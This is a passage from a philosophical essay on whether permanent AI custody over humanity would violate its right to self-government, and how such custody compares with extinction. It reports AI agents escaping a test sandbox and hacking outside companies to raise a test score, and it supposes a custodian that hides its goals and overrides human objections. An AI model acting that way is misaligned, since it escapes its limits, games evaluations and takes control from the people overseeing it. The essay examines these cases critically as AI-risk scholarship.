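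The two conceptions can also differ on when a complaint ends. American planters overthrew Hawaii's queen in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. In the 1950s more than nine in ten voters supported statehood, and Stilz thinks that by then any reason to restore independence had lapsed. The ballot did not offer independence, and many of the voters came from families that had arrived after the overthrow, so the vote was an imperfect measure of what Native Hawaiians wanted. On the collective conception, a people's complaint can fade as new members come to want different things. On the corporate conception, the old nation might still have its complaint, although it would be strange to act on a grievance that hardly any living member shared.

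The corporate conception gives the clearest answer about people born under custody. But humanity's claim to hold the right at all is weak on this conception, because a group can outlive its members without having interests of its own.

### Counting the same wrong twice

Suppose a married couple own a car together and someone steals it. The thief has wronged the husband and the wife, and we could also say he has wronged the couple. But a court that convicted him of three thefts would be mistaken, because there is only one car.

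A case against custody can make the same mistake. If humanity's right rests on the interest that each of eight billion people has in deciding their future together, we can't count eight billion violations of that interest and then add a violation of humanity's right. Renzo's answer of "both" describes one wrong in two ways. On the collective conception, custody wrongs eight billion people jointly. This differs from a list of separate injuries because no one person could make the whole complaint alone, but the wrong still matters only because of what custody does to those people.

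The corporate conception does allow an additional wrong, because it treats humanity as having interests of its own. But how serious that wrong is depends on how much those interests matter apart from everything that matters to individual people. Someone who thinks only individuals ultimately matter will give this wrong no extra weight.

Adding losses together isn't always double counting. A Kenyan farmer under custody might lose a say in both Kenya's affairs and the world's, and these can be separate losses when they concern different decisions. If the custodian takes over Kenya's schools, it takes away a decision from Kenyans, and if it forbids anyone to settle Mars, it takes away another from everyone. But if it limits how much coal Kenya may burn, it takes away only one decision, even though Kenya and humanity might both claim that the decision was theirs.

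## Who would wrong humanity, and could humanity consent?

Custody can wrong humanity only if someone commits the wrong. A flood can destroy a town's ability to govern itself as thoroughly as an invading army can, but nobody accuses the river of violating the town's rights. If an AI system is like the river in this respect, either someone else has wronged humanity or humanity has only suffered a misfortune. Humanity might also have no complaint if it had agreed to custody, just as a stranger who naps in your bed doesn't wrong you if you invited him to.

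### Can an AI system wrong anyone?

Christian List and Philip Pettit require groups with rights to make commitments and answer for them, and they understand persons in much the same way. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that something is a person because of what it can do, whatever it is made of. On their view, a person is an agent that can take part in a system of obligations, recognizing what it owes others and what they owe it.

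In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List extends this approach to machines. He sets three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must be able to judge what is right or wrong and respond appropriately to that judgment. It must also have the information it needs to judge its options, and enough control to choose between them. A dog pursues goals but fails the first condition, because we can train it but can't persuade it with a moral argument. List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't meet all three conditions, though he doesn't claim that any had done so when he wrote the paper.

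The custodian would probably have more information and control than any human ruler has had, so the first condition is the hard one to meet. Talking fluently about ethics, as chatbots now do, is not enough. Suppose a Kenyan delegate to the annual assembly tells the custodian that taking more farmland would break a promise. The custodian follows her argument, suggests a better version of it, and takes the land anyway. A human tyrant might do the same, and we would blame him because he could have acted on the argument. But if moral arguments could change what the custodian does only by affecting factory output, then the custodian can describe obligations without being able to act on them. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about whether to blame psychopaths, some of whom know what other people call wrong.

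A system's behavior may not show whether it can respect others' rights. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The agents were clearly pursuing a goal, but that doesn't tell us whether they could have held back because the companies had a right to be left alone.

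On List's view, calling the custodian a person would not give it a claim to share in government. He thinks responsible AI systems might have limited rights, as companies do, and companies can own property and sue without having a vote. He would consider a stronger moral status only for conscious systems. So the custodian could owe humanity a duty not to rule it, even if it had no claim to a say in how the world is run.

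Some philosophers think that even something with no control over what it does can violate a right. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Self-Defense* (1991) that a man who falls toward you from a cliff, through no fault of his own, will violate your right not to be killed if he lands on you. Michael Otsuka replied that the falling man can no more violate a right than a falling stone can. Otsuka's reply seems right, and it probably also covers a custodian that plans carefully but can't respond to moral reasons, because a tiger stalking a villager also pursues a goal and doesn't wrong him.

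People would still be entitled to take back control from such a system without having to show that it had wronged them, just as you can move a boulder that has rolled across your driveway.

### Developers, states or nobody

Even if the custodian can't wrong anyone, its makers can. List thinks people are responsible for what an AI system does only if they operated, authorized or designed it, and even then it depends on the case. He compares a designer to a parent, whom we don't normally blame for what an adult child does. This comparison is too lenient on the developers of a system that might take over the world. Unlike parents, they can shape its goals and test it before release, and they may have reason to fear that it will end human self-government.

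The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that manufacturers cannot be responsible for learning machines whose behavior they cannot predict. List doubts that unpredictability is enough to excuse them. In any case, today's developers can hardly claim that losing control would be a complete surprise. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

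Developers might wrong humanity just by imposing the risk of AI custody. If humans jointly have a right to decide their common future, they should be the ones to decide whether to gamble with it. A trustee who bets a child's inheritance on a horse wrongs the child even if the horse wins. If custody does follow, the developers also share responsibility for what it does to people born much later, just as soldiers who lay a landmine are responsible for injuring a farmer who steps on it after they have died.

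Developers often answer that stopping alone would achieve nothing. "Pacing the Frontier" says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The strength of this excuse depends on how the risk arises. Suppose five companies are racing, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of building a system that takes over. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. One company could reduce it to about 7.8 percent by dropping out, which would be a large benefit for the whole world. But if only the winner's system matters, and any winner would build an equally dangerous one, dropping out would not reduce the risk.

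Even in the second case, competition excuses a company only for failing to stop alone, not for refusing to stop together with the others. In an open letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urge the companies to agree on a common pace until work on alignment and safety has overtaken the race. The companies may have a partial answer, since coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust issues, as Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", notes in a comment that thezvi quotes. If competition law stands in the way, some of the responsibility belongs to the governments that could change it.

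List argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that a company or government with its own procedures for making moral judgments can be responsible even when no single person in it deserves much blame. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List thinks it would have been better to hold the company itself responsible. The same reasoning would apply if a takeover resulted from many small lapses at an AI company.

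States can also wrong humanity by failing to prevent a takeover. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, say that no government should permit fully automated self-improvement in AI systems without the means to monitor it and, if necessary, halt it. Failing to prevent a wrong is usually less serious than committing it, but a government that licenses a company's data centers and buys its products bears some responsibility for what the company does. The United States would bear much more of the blame than Lesotho, because it could stop several of the leading developers by law and Lesotho could not stop any of them.

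To avoid cases where nobody answers for a harm, List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself, or a legal representative, is fit to be held responsible. Insurance or other assets could back that responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. A more basic problem for custody is that once a custodian controls the courts, nobody can enforce a judgment without its permission, and no insurer could give humanity back its self-government. Liability could therefore help only beforehand, by making companies more careful.

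There may also be nobody to blame. Suppose the engineers were careful, the regulators checked everything they reasonably could, and a freak error put the custodian in power anyway. List accepts that an AI system can cause harm even though everyone involved acted conscientiously. He adds that needing somebody to blame doesn't make something responsible, just as it wouldn't make a hurricane responsible for the damage it does. So if the custodian couldn't respond to moral reasons either, humanity would have suffered an enormous loss but no wrong. The absence of a wrong would not make the loss smaller or give the custodian any right to stay.

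### Can a people give itself away?

In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that since one person may make himself another's slave, a whole people may do the same. Jean-Jacques Rousseau attacked this argument in *The Social Contract* (1762). He wrote that a man who sells himself at least gets his keep, but a king lives off his subjects instead of feeding them. Peace is not enough in return, he argued, because dungeons are peaceful too. Anyone who gave himself away for nothing would be mad, as would a whole people that did so, and madness cannot create a right. Rousseau added that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, who are born free.

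Rousseau's point about bad bargains is weaker against a custodian that would make people rich. But he also had an objection that does not depend on what people get in return. He thought a people that simply promises to obey dissolves itself by that promise, because it no longer has a will of its own. It can let someone else carry out its decisions, but not make them. If he is right, humanity could not make a binding agreement with a custodian in the ordinary way, because the agreement would end humanity's existence as a party to it.

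John Stuart Mill gave a related argument in *On Liberty* (1859). We usually let a man run his own life because we respect his freedom. If he sells himself into slavery, he uses his freedom once and then loses it for good, so respect for his freedom can't be a reason to hold him to the sale. Mill concluded that the law should not enforce such a contract. People under AI custody would be much freer than slaves because they would keep their local freedoms. But humanity as a whole would give up all its later choices about where civilization goes, which is fairly close to the case Mill described.

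Thomas Paine wrote *Rights of Man* (1791) in answer to Edmund Burke, who had appealed to the English Parliament's promise after the revolution of 1688 to submit itself and its descendants to the crown forever. Paine called governing beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". He argued that old laws still bind living people because they consent to them by not repealing them. This explanation would fail under irreversible AI custody, because leaving something in place doesn't show consent when people can't repeal it.

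One could object that a right to self-government is odd if it doesn't include the right to give self-government up. People often make irreversible choices, such as donating a kidney. Peoples can too, since international law lets a territory merge with another state without keeping a right to leave. The US Supreme Court held in 1869 that Texas could not leave the Union on its own, and few people think this makes Texans a subject people. However, Texans vote in federal elections and can serve as president, while people under custody would have no share in the power over them.

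The choice theory of rights also supports the opposing view. If you can release your neighbor from a debt, it is not obvious why humanity couldn't release a custodian from its duty not to rule. And if the reason for stopping people from giving up control is their own good, that reason looks uncomfortably like the custodian's reason for ruling them.

Mill's argument is open to this charge of paternalism, but the arguments about children and later generations are not, because they protect people who never agreed. Suppose the last generation of humans is a few million childless adults. They all understand exactly what a custodian would do, and they all freely ask it to take over. It is hard to see whom this would wrong, as long as none of them changed their mind. So the right to self-government may not be inalienable in every possible case, but any realistic case will involve people who disagree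 and people who are not yet born.

### A referendum that passes by 70 percent

Suppose the world holds a referendum on whether to put an AI system in permanent control of civilization. Of eight billion people, four billion vote, and the rest are children or adults who don't vote. The proposal gets 2.8 billion votes, or 70 percent. That would be a landslide in most national elections, but only 35 percent of the people alive have voted yes.

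The voters would first need to know what they were agreeing to. They might knowingly choose a system whose goals they didn't share, much as you can hire a plumber who only wants your money. But you can dismiss a plumber who does bad work. Voters choosing a permanent ruler would need to know how it would behave once nobody could remove it, and nobody can tell them that now. Xerxes, a Google DeepMind researcher, says in a comment collected by thezvi that we can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will go on behaving well when it matters. If that were still true in 2050, even the best-informed voter would be guessing. And if the system had hidden its real goals, people would not have consented to the ruler they got.

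Some kinds of pressure could also invalidate the vote. A patient who agrees to surgery because she would die without it has given valid consent, while a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has not. The difference is that the surgeon did not cause the patient's illness. If people voted for custody to escape a climate disaster, their consent might be valid. If they voted for it because companies had flooded the world with dangerous AI systems and were now selling protection from them, the vote would be much more like the robbery. *When Autonomy Breaks* describes a subtler kind of pressure, in a future where people either let a smarter system decide or insist on their freedom and get worse results. That choice may be hard without being coerced, but it becomes coerced if the system itself is making the results of deciding for themselves worse.

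The 1.2 billion people who voted no have a different complaint. Losing a vote does not normally wrong anyone, partly because the losers can campaign to reverse the result next time, but no later vote could reverse this one. Whether a majority can give up the right for everyone also depends on how the right belongs to humanity. On the corporate conception, a large majority might be able to decide for the whole group, as shareholders can vote to sell a company. On the collective conception, this is less clear. If ten siblings own a house jointly, seven of them can't usually sell the other three's shares. If 90 percent of Kenyans had voted no, it would be strange to tell them that voters in other countries had consented on their behalf.

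Requiring a bigger majority would shrink this problem, but it would do nothing for people born later. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson used mortality tables to estimate how long one generation's decisions could fairly bind the next. He found that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that no constitution or law should last longer than that. People live longer now, but by 2160 almost certainly everyone who had voted in 2050 would be dead, and the custodian would be ruling a population that had never chosen it. Every generation leaves its successors some things they can't undo, such as the extinction of the dodo, but a custodian would also take away their power to decide what to do next.

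Being able to leave would fix much of this. Voters who had been misinformed or frightened could reverse their decision, the minority could try to win the next vote, and children could choose for themselves when they grew up. But a referendum that allowed this would not have approved irreversible custody. One compromise is to put the system in charge for 30 years and have it hand back control automatically. That would help later generations a good deal, but it would still be custody for those 30 years, and people would need their own way to enforce the end date.

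So the referendum would change who was wronged and who was responsible, but it would not remove the wrong. Someone who freely voted yes and understood the risks well would have little to complain about unless she later changed her mind. The minority, the children and everyone born afterward would have a strong complaint, and part of it would be against the 2.8 billion people who gave away something that was not theirs alone. In this case most of the wrongdoers could be human, even if the AI system could not wrong anyone.

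### Surrender without a vote

Humanity may never be asked to consent to AI custody. *When Autonomy Breaks* reports that people already let software choose their songs, that dating apps are trying out AI matchmaking, and that many people ask chatbots for medical and legal advice. In one study it cites, 23.1 percent of students said they used ChatGPT to draft their assignments. None of this is AI custody, and anyone can stop at any time. But if enough companies, ministries and armies delegated decisions in the same way, humanity could gradually lose its influence without ever deciding to.

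People might voluntarily take each step toward AI control without ever consenting to the result. Suppose every farmer in a village sells his field to the same company for a fair price. After the last sale, the company controls all the land and water, and the village can no longer decide anything important. Each farmer had the right to sell his own field, but none had the right to give up the village's power to govern itself, and nobody asked the villagers whether they wanted to.

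A defender of AI control could say that people had tacitly consented by going along with it. In 1748, David Hume rejected a similar argument, that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep freely accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea. In the early stages of delegation to AI, people can still back out, so going along carries some weight as consent, but it carries less as the alternatives disappear. People who refused to delegate anything would also end up under AI control.

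*When Autonomy Breaks* compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a judge appoints a guardian for someone who can't manage her own affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. A court had to approve that arrangement, and a court eventually ended it. Humanity, by contrast, would have come under AI control without a hearing and would have no court to ask for release.

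Gradual delegation therefore has a weaker claim to count as consent than the referendum, which at least put the question to everyone. But it may involve less wrongdoing, because the students and farmers have done nothing seriously wrong and perhaps no company or government planned the outcome. The most plausible wrongdoers would be governments that saw where things were heading and never asked their citizens about it. If nobody could have foreseen the loss, it would again be a misfortune rather than a wrong.

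### What the public appeals ask for

People have begun to demand a say in such decisions, though mostly without claiming a right on humanity's behalf. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by more than 71,000 people, calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and there was "strong public buy-in". An introductory note lists losses of freedom, dignity and control, and possible extinction, among the signatories' concerns.

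Under the second condition, the public could refuse superintelligence even if every scientist agreed that it was safe. But the Statement does not explain why the public should have this veto or mention any right of humanity or of peoples. It also does not specify how to measure buy-in or which public counts. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, who complains that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". He adds that the institute did ask, and that people found it unacceptable. However, the poll that accompanied the Statement covered only the United States, where 64 percent of respondents thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable.

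"Pacing the Frontier", which 1,224 employees of AI companies had signed when thezvi reprinted it, is more cautious. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They want "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

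The letter is a request about safety and coordination, and it contains no claim that humanity has a right to decide. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, raises the issue in a separate comment. He agrees with his company's stated view that democratic processes should settle the pace of progress, and adds that the public can't make democratic decisions without the necessary information. Little can be read into the omission, since thezvi thinks the letter was deliberately vague so that people with different views of the risks could all sign.

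*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) comes closer to a claim of self-government. Its signatories include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. They insist that humanity must remain in control and that major changes to work, society and civic life need democratic support. They oppose legal personhood for AI systems and say that nobody should design systems that would deserve it. They also want developers and deployers to be legally liable, without being able to shift that liability onto an AI system. On List and Pettit's view, a system that could take part in obligations would already be a person, whatever its legal status. Following the Declaration would therefore mean building only systems that can't wrong anyone, so that responsibility always stayed with humans and their organizations.

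The Declaration does not state outright that humanity has a right to govern itself, but two of its principles bear directly on the referendum. Humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and AI development must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". A vote for permanent custody would follow the first principle but breach the second. The two are compatible only if later generations must also be free to choose whether to delegate.

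## How does the lost right bear on comparing custody with extinction?

The introductory note to the *Statement on Superintelligence* mentions both loss of control and possible extinction but does not rank them. Researchers often put both in one category. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which leaves humanity with only bad futures. This could mean extinction, a collapse of civilization from which the survivors never recover, or what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a form so bad that it has little or no value.

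Nobody could escape permanent custody, but a mild form of it would hardly be a dystopia in the usual sense. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) counts it as an existential catastrophe if a misaligned AI disempowers humanity but conserves it, much as people conserve giant pandas. But the future in that example has almost no value, whereas under mild custody people would still fall in love, raise children and argue about local festivals. Whether mild custody is also an existential catastrophe therefore depends on how much of the value of humanity's future comes from humanity deciding that future for itself.

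In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) measures the value of humanity's future by how much value the world would lose if everyone died painlessly right now. An event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of that value, such as 90 percent, after weighting each possible future by its probability. Immediate extinction destroys all of it, so custody could be worse only if a world under custody were worse than a world without people. For the lost right alone to make it that bad, the loss would have to outweigh everything good in the lives of billions of people.

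A measure like this can also miss what the right is about. Greaves thinks that replacing human beings with other intelligent and sentient beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Someone who believes humanity has a right to govern itself would still object if those beings had taken over by force.

### Three views of extinction

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres sorted views about human extinction into three groups, which differ mainly over whether an empty world is bad.

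People who hold an equivalence view think extinction is only as bad as the process of dying out. On this view, it would be horrifying if an AI system killed everyone, because of the suffering and the billions of premature deaths. But nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely decided not to have children and humanity died out over 120 years. Nobody would be left to lack self-government, as people under custody do. Custody would therefore be worse than voluntary extinction, and the lost right could be the reason. This applies only if people choose extinction freely, because a system that manipulated them into childlessness would have made their most important decision for them.

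People who hold a further-loss view think an empty world is bad in itself, in addition to any deaths that led to it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between 99 percent of humanity dying and everyone dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent dying, because only total extinction ends the human future. Others point to unfinished projects, such as a complete science or a lasting peace, and humanity's self-government could be another. Extinction would end them all, whereas mild custody might leave many of the others intact. Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population. A custodian could let all of them be born and still take away their say over civilization. But for someone who mainly hopes that people will settle the galaxy, a custodian that kept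 them on Earth would be almost as bad as extinction.

Pro-extinctionists think an empty world would be better than one with people in it. David Benatar, for example, argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure isn't bad unless somebody misses it. He would rank both custody and a self-governing humanity below an empty world, so the lost right does not explain his ranking. Like most pro-extinctionists, he also rejects killing people to bring about extinction, so he would not welcome a system that killed everyone.

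### The same loss on both sides

Patrick Henry is supposed to have told a Virginia convention in 1775, "give me liberty, or give me death." Someone who feels this way about humanity may think extinction would be better than permanent rule by a machine.

But extinction ends self-government too. An AI system that killed everyone would settle humanity's future without humanity's consent, just as a custodian would, and it would also destroy the group that held the right. Whatever the loss of self-government counts for, it counts against both outcomes, so it can't by itself make custody worse than extinction. Extinction then adds eight billion deaths. (Henry was also choosing for himself. A person may prefer death to subjection, but that doesn't entitle her to choose death for everyone else.)

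The argument works on both conceptions of group rights. If humanity is a single entity, custody is like falsely imprisoning it for life and extinction is like murdering it, and most people think murder is worse. If the right belongs to human beings jointly, killing them takes away their share in governing along with everything else they have.

Some extinctions would not violate the right. If an asteroid killed everyone, nobody would have wronged humanity, whereas an AI custodian that could respond to moral reasons would wrong humanity. It doesn't follow that custody would be worse. A lightning strike that burns down a crowded theater is far worse than the theft of a wallet, even though only the theft involves someone wronging another person.

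The argument is vulnerable because it treats the lack of self-government in an empty world as a loss, which people who hold an equivalence view deny. They can agree that a killer violates humanity's right once, at the moment of killing, but they will point out that a custodian goes on violating it for as long as people exist.

### A violation in every generation

Custody looks much worse than extinction if we compare the number of people whose right to self-government each would violate. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived for 80 years, about ten billion people would be born each century. After a thousand years, the custodian would have denied self-government to 100 billion people born under its rule, as well as to the eight billion alive at the takeover. An AI system that killed everyone on its first day would have wronged only those eight billion.

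Judging futures only by how many violations they contain has strange results. A dictator who censored newspapers could reduce his future acts of censorship by shooting all the journalists, but he would not become more respectful of press freedom. Like custody, a thousand years of human self-government would include wrongs, among them a great many murders and thefts. If we counted only these violations and ignored everything good in the victims' lives, we would have to conclude that extinction was better than almost any future. That is very close to pro-extinctionism, which most people who care about self-government would not accept.

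People born under custody have a complaint of their own, but the remedy is for the custodian to step down. They could demand that and still be glad to be alive. Colonized peoples likewise demanded independence, and preventing them from having descendants would not have met that demand.

The reply shows that a long custody is worse than a short one, which is a good reason to end custody early. But it could show that custody is worse than extinction only if being ruled by a machine made people's lives not worth living. That seems very unlikely in the mild case, where people have work they chose and friends they like.

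### What Poland lost and recovered

In 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left of Poland, and for 123 years there was no fully independent Polish state. Poles rose against Russian rule in 1830 and again in 1863, and lost both times. Poland became independent again in November 1918, after the First World War brought down all three empires, though a reasonable observer in 1900 might have thought it was gone for good.

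Poland could regain its independence in 1918 only because there were still Poles who wanted a state. The Old Prussians, a Baltic people from the same region, lost their independence when the Teutonic Knights conquered them in the thirteenth century. By 1918 they had long since ceased to exist as a people, so nobody could give it back to them.

If humanity survived under custody, it would be like partitioned Poland, with a claim to self-government that somebody might one day honor. Extinction would leave nobody to benefit from an apology or a change of heart. So the right to self-government, which seemed to count equally against both outcomes, gives a reason to prefer custody if there is some hope of recovery. This reason is limited, though, because recovery would come too late for anyone who had already died under custody. A Pole who lived from 1800 to 1870 never had a share in governing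 an independent Poland, even though the country regained its independence in 1918.

Poland also had advantages that humanity would lack. Its rulers fought each other in the First World War, with Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, while a single AI custodian would have no rivals. Diplomats discussed the "Polish question" from the Congress of Vienna in 1815 to the peace conference at Versailles, but humanity would have no foreign governments to take up its case.

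### How likely is recovery?

Suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance each century of ending custody, perhaps because the custodian still needs human engineers to make its chips. The chance that humanity recovers within five centuries is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If the odds never changed, custody would last ten centuries on average. That is a very long time for the people living through it, but it is a thousandth of a million-year future. Humanity could still have nearly all the self-government that extinction would prevent.

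The chance of recovery would probably fall over time, because people would forget how to run things and the custodian would learn how to manage without them. If the chance were 10 percent in the first century and halved every century after that, the total chance would be about 18 percent after five centuries and would never reach 19 percent.

This makes it hard to say exactly when humanity has lost its potential. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. If entering the regime doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out the kind of event we should try to avoid. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. They suggest defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average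 value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Entering the regime is then one catastrophe, and losing the last hope of escape is another. Escaping is a large gain in expected value, which they call a "eucatastrophe", a word they take from J. R. R. Tolkien.

Greaves likewise thinks that a dictatorship can be an existential catastrophe even if there is about a 1 percent chance that people will overthrow it. The best possible future is then still possible, but it has become very unlikely. She also describes a resistance movement that hopes to overthrow a dictatorship, unaware that advanced AI has made it permanent. In her view, the catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, and people only learn about it when they discover that they can't escape. Under AI custody, the opening of the custodian's first fully automated chip factory might be a second catastrophe in Cotton-Barratt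 and Ord's sense, even if nobody noticed any difference.

If there is no chance of recovery, only the standing claim remains. An innocent man serving a life sentence has a claim to be free even if nobody will ever release him, and anyone who knowingly keeps him there wrongs him, but the claim does not free him. Humanity's claim would be equally useless in practice, so judged by this right alone, custody that could never end would be no better than extinction. Some people might think it slightly worse, because having a claim that a ruler refuses forever seems worse than having no claim. The main reason to prefer even this custody to extinction is that billions of people would have lives worth living, and that reason does not depend on any group right.

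### How much risk is self-government worth?

People are more likely to face a choice between custody and some risk of extinction than between custody and certain extinction. When extinction is only a risk, the lost right can make a difference even if custody is much better than extinction.

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a similar choice. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1 percent risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control and the loss of cultural and moral diversity would make civilization 5 percent less valuable at all future times. Humanity can expect 99 percent of the value of a safe and free future without the world government, but only 95 percent with it. So the world government is the worse choice, even though extinction is far worse than living under it.

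The same calculation works for AI custody. If permanent custody made humanity's future 20 percent less valuable, it would be worth accepting only to avoid an extinction risk of more than 20 percent. Someone who gave self-government no value might accept mild custody to avoid a risk of 1 percent. Nobody knows the right percentage, which also depends on whether people could end custody later.

Some people would object to putting any percentage on a right, because they think of rights mainly as limits on what others may do to us. On this view, humanity might have good reason to choose custody over a high risk of extinction, but that reason alone would not entitle an AI system or its developers to make the choice for everyone.

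### Without a group right

Someone who denies that humanity has any right as a group could still think custody would be a disaster, because each person would have lost an equal say and would live at the custodian's mercy. She might also regret everything people could have done if the custodian had let them, such as settling other planets.

She would have another reason to worry about the comparison with extinction, because people might not survive a custodian that eventually wanted their farmland. Suppose that in each century of custody, people have a 10 percent chance of regaining control and a 5 percent chance of dying out. Over five centuries, they would have about a 37 percent chance of regaining control and about a 19 percent chance of dying out. If those odds never changed, the eventual chance of extinction would be one in three.
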